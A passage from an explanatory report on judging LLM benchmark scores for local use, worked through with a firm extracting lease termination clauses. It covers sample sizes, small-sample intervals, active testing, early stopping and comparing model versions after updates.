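| Qwen3-235B | 96.9 | 1 | 65.8 | 3 |
| T-pro 2.1, internal version | 93.9 | 2 | 69.6 | 1 |
| T-pro 2.1, public version | 93.8 | 3 | 66.8 | 2 |
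| T-Pro 2.0, reasoning off | 90.4 | 4 | 57.5 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 87.3 | 5 | 60.5 | 5 |
| T-Pro 2.0, reasoning on | 87.0 | 6 | 61.2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 85.8 | 7 | 59.5 | 6 |

The order differs for 6 of the 21 pairs of models. T-Tech's internal model has an advantage on the company's test because its training included other requests from the same platform, although the researchers removed the test items and close copies. The public version had no such training and beat the much larger Qwen3-235B by only one point. T-Pro 2.0 fell from fourth place to last with reasoning off. Training on internal requests can't explain that drop, since the same model came fourth with reasoning on.

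Instruction-following tests show a clearer difference. Qwen3-32B scored 77% on a public test translated into Russian whether reasoning was on or off, but on T-Tech's version it scored 79% with reasoning on and 67% with it off. Tsymboi and colleagues took the instructions in T-Tech's version from real requests, which more often demand output in an exact data format. Both tests rely largely on automatic checks, so the different inputs probably explain most of the change in results.

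Tests built from real traffic can still leave out difficult cases. Only about a third of the sampled requests yielded instructions that a program could check. For a separate test of how models call other software, the researchers dropped about 28% of examples because annotators couldn't agree on the acceptable answers or because the answer was entirely free text. As with the items chosen for the demand ratings, such filters could exclude many termination clauses. The models also all belong to the Qwen3 family or derive from it, so the comparison provides little evidence of how rankings would change among models from different developers.

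### Different inputs or a stricter standard

Reweighting would leave the score in METR's study 24 points too high, because the public and local items were the same and every item would get a weight of 1. It also could not convert a sepsis score calculated by patient into one calculated by prediction. Reweighting is better suited to the nine hospitals that tested the first sepsis program, because their patients differed. A hospital would still need separate published results for each kind of patient, and the usual assumption behind reweighting would have to hold.

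If the benchmark's publisher releases the model's answers, the lease firm can estimate the effect of its stricter standard separately. Like METR, it could have its lawyer re-mark answers that the public marking accepted. Suppose the lawyer accepts 36 of 40, or 90%. If the lawyer would also reject everything the public marking rejected, the model's score under the firm's standard is 0.9 × 88 = 79%, with a standard error of about 4 points. The stricter standard then accounts for about 9 of the 13 points between the public score and the 75% on the firm's leases.

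The other 4 points could come from different inputs or from luck, since the difference between 79% and 75% has a standard error of about 8 points. If the firm has the lawyer re-mark answers from each category, it can reweight the stricter scores to match its own mix of leases. But that would use the lawyer's time on public documents, and the same hours spent on the firm's own leases would measure both effects together.

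### Why the typical gap is unknown

These cases are too few and too different from each other to give firms a correction they could subtract from a public score. They may also overrepresent failures, because a disappointing result for a widely used product attracts attention, which gives researchers more reason to publish it. If half of all published scores held up but researchers reported failures twice as often as successes, two thirds of the reported cases would be failures. Patel and colleagues worry about the opposite bias in medicine, where studies with poor results may be less likely to be published, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

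Systems and tests also change. METR used results that Epoch AI had collected on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software around the models and raised their token limits, and its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that performance improved significantly. Subtracting METR's 24 points from a newer score would combine two different test setups.

Old versions can also stay in use long after a better one appears. Epic released its second sepsis program in 2022, but in August 2025 more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first. Those organizations could not rely on the second version's good results, even though both versions had the same name. The lease firm should record the exact model version, prompt and software that produced its result of 30 out of 40, because that result may not apply if any of them changes.

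## How many local tests are needed

The number of leases the firm should mark depends on what it will do with the result. Suppose a lawyer takes 20 minutes to extract a termination clause from scratch and 12 minutes to check the model's answer, and has to start again if the answer is wrong. If the model's accuracy is p, a lease takes 12 + 20(1 − p) minutes on average, so using the model saves time only if p is above 60%. Suppose also that the firm would use the answers unchecked only if accuracy were at least 95%. Its result of 30 out of 40 already rules out unchecked use, but doesn't quite settle whether checked use would save time.

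### Estimating accuracy within a margin

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Setting that distance equal to a margin d and solving for the number of leases gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If accuracy is near 80%, estimating it with a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires testing 62 leases. A margin of 5 points requires 246, and 3 points requires 683. Halving the margin quadruples the number of leases needed. A firm with no idea of the accuracy can plan for 50%, the worst case, which requires 97, 385 or 1,068 leases for the same three margins.

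A wide margin is enough if the accuracy is far from the firm's threshold. To approve checked use, the firm needs a share of right answers that exceeds 60% by 1.96 standard errors, calculated at 60%. To have an 80% chance of reaching that bar, the true accuracy p must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, calculated at p:

p − 0.6 = ( 1.96√(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84√(p(1 − p)) ) / √n

If the true accuracy is 75%, this takes 78 leases. At 65%, this takes about 740, but the model would then save only one minute per lease, so the firm has little reason to test that many.

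### Showing that failures are rare

For unchecked use, the firm wants evidence that the accuracy is at least some level p₀. A model with exactly that accuracy gets n independent leases right with probability p₀ⁿ. If the firm approves only a model with no failures, and wants at most a 5% chance of approving one that falls short, it needs p₀ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or

n ≥ log 0.05 / log p₀

This is roughly 3 / (1 − p₀). If the firm allows one failure, the chance of passing becomes p₀ⁿ + n·p₀ⁿ⁻¹(1 − p₀), and the required number rises by more than half:

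| Accuracy to show | Leases with no failures | Leases with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The firm has to choose a column before it sees any results. If it starts with 59 leases and extends the test to 93 after a single failure, a model with 95% accuracy passes 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

Good models often fail these tests. A model with 97% accuracy gets all 59 leases right only 17% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy does so 55% of the time. Allowing one failure in 93 leases raises the 99% model's chance of passing to 76%. The marking also has to be more accurate than the model. A lawyer who wrongly rejects one right answer in 100 would fail even a perfect model on the 299-lease test 95% of the time.

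### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed success rate. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the interval on simulated results for models with accuracies anywhere from 0% to 100%. With 100 items, it contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did so less often.

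The interval fails because its standard error comes from the observed share, so a lucky sample produces both a high estimate and a narrow interval. A model with 95% accuracy gets 40 out of 40 leases right 13% of the time, and the interval then runs from 100% to 100%. Across all possible samples of 40 for this model, the interval contains the true accuracy 87% of the time.

The Wilson interval instead calculates the standard error at each candidate accuracy. It keeps every p that satisfies

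|observed share − p| ≤ 1.96√( p(1 − p) / n )

For the same model and sample size, its coverage is 95%. A simple Bayesian interval does about as well. It treats all accuracies as equally likely before the test, which amounts to adding one right and one wrong answer to the count. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting Beta distribution. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either interval.

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
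|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 | 62–88% | 60–86% | 60–86% |
| 39 of 40 | 93–102% | 87–99.6% | 87–99.4% |
| 40 of 40 | 100–100% | 91–100% | 91–99.9% |

For the firm's result of 30 out of 40, the better intervals exclude the public score of 88%. Their lower limits are just under 60%, so the firm can't yet be confident that using the model and checking its output saves time.

### What a prediction is worth in labels

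A prediction can replace some of the marking. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. A direct estimate from m labels has a variance of p(1 − p)/m, and setting that equal to τ² gives

m = p(1 − p) / τ²

The prediction is then as precise as an estimate from m labels. If we also have an estimate from n real labels, combining the two with the best weights, as in shrinkage, gives the precision of n + m labels.

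Published errors are usually medians or means. For a bell curve, the median error is 0.674τ and the mean is 0.798τ. At an accuracy of 80%, some of the predictions described earlier would be worth the following:

| Prediction | Published error | τ | Worth in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress, main test | Median 4.6 points | 6.8 points | 34 |
| Krumdick and colleagues, after 16 answers | Mean 7 points | 8.8 points | 21 |
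| Helm and colleagues, 10 older models | Mean 13.9 points | 17.4 points | 5 |
| GPT-5, from a description | Mean 14.6 points | 18.3 points | 5 |

These figures are illustrative and apply to the leases only if lease extraction resembles the tasks on which the researchers measured the errors. Assuming a bell curve also understates BenchPress's errors. It implies 90% intervals 22 points wide, but the actual intervals are about 27 points wide, which corresponds to 24 labels.

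Even a prediction as informative as 34 labels helps much more when the target margin is wide than when it is narrow. For a margin of 10 points, it cuts the number of leases needed from 62 to 28. For 5 points, the number falls only from 246 to 212, and for 3 points from 683 to 649.

At an accuracy of 99%, p(1 − p) is so small that a prediction with a τ of 6.8 points replaces only two labels. The most reliable fifth of BenchPress's predictions had a median error of 1.8 points, and a prediction that accurate would replace about 14. To replace 200 of the 299 labels, a prediction would need a τ of 0.7 points on tasks like this one, and the firm would have to mark a great many leases to establish that. Automatic grading also adds little when mistakes are this rare. A firm that needs 99% accuracy therefore has to mark nearly all 299 leases.

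### More leases or more runs

Repeated runs reduce only the within-lease part of the variance. With W for that part, V for the part between leases and K for the number of runs, the average over n leases has a variance of

(V + W/K) / n

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example where success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so that V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Running each item twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

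Repeated runs help less with the leases. In the earlier example of five runs each, the model's answers varied on 8 of the 40 leases, with success rates of around 50% on those 8. That makes W about 0.05 and V about 0.14. Going from one run to five lowers the standard error from 6.8 to 6.1 points, and marking 11 more leases would lower it by the same amount. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise finds that differences between items account for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, and uses its budget to add items first.

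Repeats can still be worthwhile if they cost much less than new leases. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs is

K = √( (W / V) × (cost of a new lease / cost of another run) )

If finding the right answer takes 20 minutes and marking another run against it takes 2, this gives about two runs per lease.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, used repeats differently. They wanted the average score on a fixed set of coding tasks over five runs each, but had the budget for only a quarter of those runs. They ran every task once and a random quarter of the tasks twice, then used how often the two runs of a task disagreed to bound how far the missing runs could move the average. The median interval was 31% narrower than with runs chosen at random. However, the interval covers only those tasks, and the firm also needs to allow for leases it hasn't seen.

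If leases come in groups of g from the same template, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the variance of the estimated success rate grows by a factor of 1 + (g − 1)r. Forty leases, four from each of ten templates, with a correlation of 0.3 give as much information as 40 / 1.9 ≈ 21 independent leases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage, so the test gave only as much information as a ninth as many independent questions. The firm should therefore sample many templates, with few leases from each. The usual correction for grouping also fails when there are only a few groups, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

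### Choosing which leases to mark

Active testing chooses the items that seem likely to be most informative. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025), a second model that takes little compute to run estimates the right answers. Items are more likely to be selected if the tested model's answers look doubtful against those estimates, and they count for less in the average to correct for this oversampling.

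On four text classification tasks with Llama 2 models, this method reduced the squared error by a median of 32% compared with random selection. But the score being estimated penalises confident mistakes very heavily, so a few items could dominate the total. The gain is probably smaller when answers are simply marked right or wrong. The method also did badly on one dataset because it tended to select items with wrong answer keys. Of the 45 items with the highest penalties, 75% had a wrong key, so a firm using this method would need to mark answers especially carefully.

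*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) adapted this method to written answers and found that it no longer beat random selection. The paper then tested a simpler method, in which a weaker model answers each question ten times. The questions go into five groups by how much those answers vary, and the less certain groups get more of the labels. Weighting each group by its size keeps the estimate unbiased. This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random selection for the same precision. For example, estimating GPT-5.4's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond took 22 labels instead of 30.

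The lease firm could group its leases by whether they have amendments. The best share of labels for each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. If 60% of leases have no amendment and the model is 85% accurate on those and 60% accurate on the rest, the best split is close to half and half. This reduces the variance by only 10%, so 72 labels give about the same precision as 80 without grouping. Estimating the split from a small pilot can also give worse results than dividing the labels equally. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which this happened because the pilot was noisy.

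If many older models have answered the same items, their results can also guide which items to choose. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) used such results to beat random selection, even for models stronger than all the older ones, contrary to the general finding of Zhang and colleagues. But the method reverts to random selection when too many items have the same pattern of results across the older models, which is likely when there are only a few of them, so it helps little with a new private test.

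### Stopping early

If a model gets 30 of 40 answers right, the Wilson interval's lower limit is 59.8%. One more right answer would raise it to 60.7%. A firm that keeps marking one lease at a time until the limit passes 60% has many chances to reach that threshold by luck. For an ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate, checking the results at ten evenly spaced points and stopping at the first favourable one raises the error rate to about 19%.

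A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned looks, so a firm that looks twice uses 97.5% intervals each time. Statisticians have also developed wider intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a Bayesian rule from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when the interval for a score is narrow enough, or when more data have almost stopped narrowing it. In tests with about 200 items and ten runs of each item, the rule would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, and 59% to 84% when answers were marked only right or wrong. Scores from the shortened tests differed from those of the full tests by an average of 0.6 points.

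Most of those savings wouldn't carry over to the lease firm. The full tests had about 2,000 runs, so even a saving of 84% leaves 320, far more than the firm plans to mark. Pilditch notes that smaller tests leave less to save. The rule also guarantees only that the interval is narrow, and a narrow interval may not contain the true value. In a simulation with right-or-wrong marks, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The firm could use such a rule to save computing costs, but shouldn't approve a model just because its interval cleared a threshold when testing stopped.

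### A plan for the lease firm

Suppose the firm's 40 marked leases were the start of a larger test. The whole plan might look like this:

1. **Set the terms.** The firm writes down its two thresholds, 60% for checked use and 95% for unchecked use, and the rule for marking an answer right. It fixes the model version, prompt and software.
2. **Draw the sample.** It picks 80 leases at random from current work and puts them in random order. The lawyer extracts each clause before seeing the model's answer. Since the firm needs these clauses anyway, the test adds little work beyond the comparison.
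3. **Mark 30.** The firm will drop the model if it gets fewer than 18 right. This early look can't raise the chance of wrongly approving a model, because the firm can only reject at this point. A model with 75% accuracy would fail it about 2% of the time. Here the model gets 22 right. One with 95% accuracy would do that badly less than once in 10,000 tries, so unchecked use is already out of the question.
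4. **Mark the other 50.** The firm passes 30 out of 40 on the way and carries on, as planned. It ends with 60 out of 80, and the Wilson interval runs from 65% to 83%. Checked use therefore saves time, probably about 3 minutes per lease.
5. **Read the 20 wrong answers.** Suppose 15 of them involve letters that the search software never passed to the model. The firm fixes the software, but can't use the same 80 leases to test the fix, because it designed the fix around them. To approve unchecked use, it needs 59 new leases with no failures, or 93 with at most one.

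The firm leaves the regression's prediction of 86% out of the decision, because its other tasks don't involve such letters.

### Testing again after an update

The firm should repeat the test whenever the model version, prompt or software changes, and draw new leases when it takes on a client with different documents. After an update, it can run the new version on the old leases and compare the two versions lease by lease. The same leases are usually hard for both versions, so this removes much of the sampling error from the comparison.

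Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example using HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For two models with about 50% accuracy, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores which problems each model solved. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang finds that variation in a model's answers between runs usually adds more noise to such comparisons than the choice of problems does, so repeated runs are more useful here than in estimating a single model's accuracy.

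Suppose the new version gets 66 of the 80 leases right instead of 60. It corrects ten old mistakes and makes four new ones. If c is the share of leases on which the marks differ and d is the difference in accuracy, the standard error of the difference is

√( (c − d²) / n ) = √( (0.175 − 0.075²) / 80 ) = 4.6 points

Treating the two results as separate samples would give a standard error of 6.4 points instead of 4.6. The 7.5-point gain could still be due to chance, but the firm mainly needs to know that the update hasn't made things much worse. With 95% confidence, the loss is at most 1.645 × 4.6 − 7.5, or about 0.1 points, which is well within a tolerance of, say, 5 points.

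If the versions had tied while still differing on 14 leases, the firm could have ruled out only a loss of more than about 8 points. Five runs of each version would lower that to about 6 points, assuming both are as inconsistent as in the earlier example. The firm can measure this inconsistency by running the old version twice. Under the same assumption, the two runs would disagree on about 8 of the 80 leases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of check and sets its tolerances before testing.

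Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, suggest using an older version's results as the starting point for estimating a newer one's accuracy. They show a benefit in simulations but leave a full study to later work. In a safety check after an update, this method could hide the drop in accuracy that the firm is looking for. If the new version got 20 of 40 new leases right, its accuracy on them would be 50%, which is below the firm's threshold for checked use. Adding the old version's 60 out of 80 at full weight would raise the estimate to 67%, which is above the threshold.
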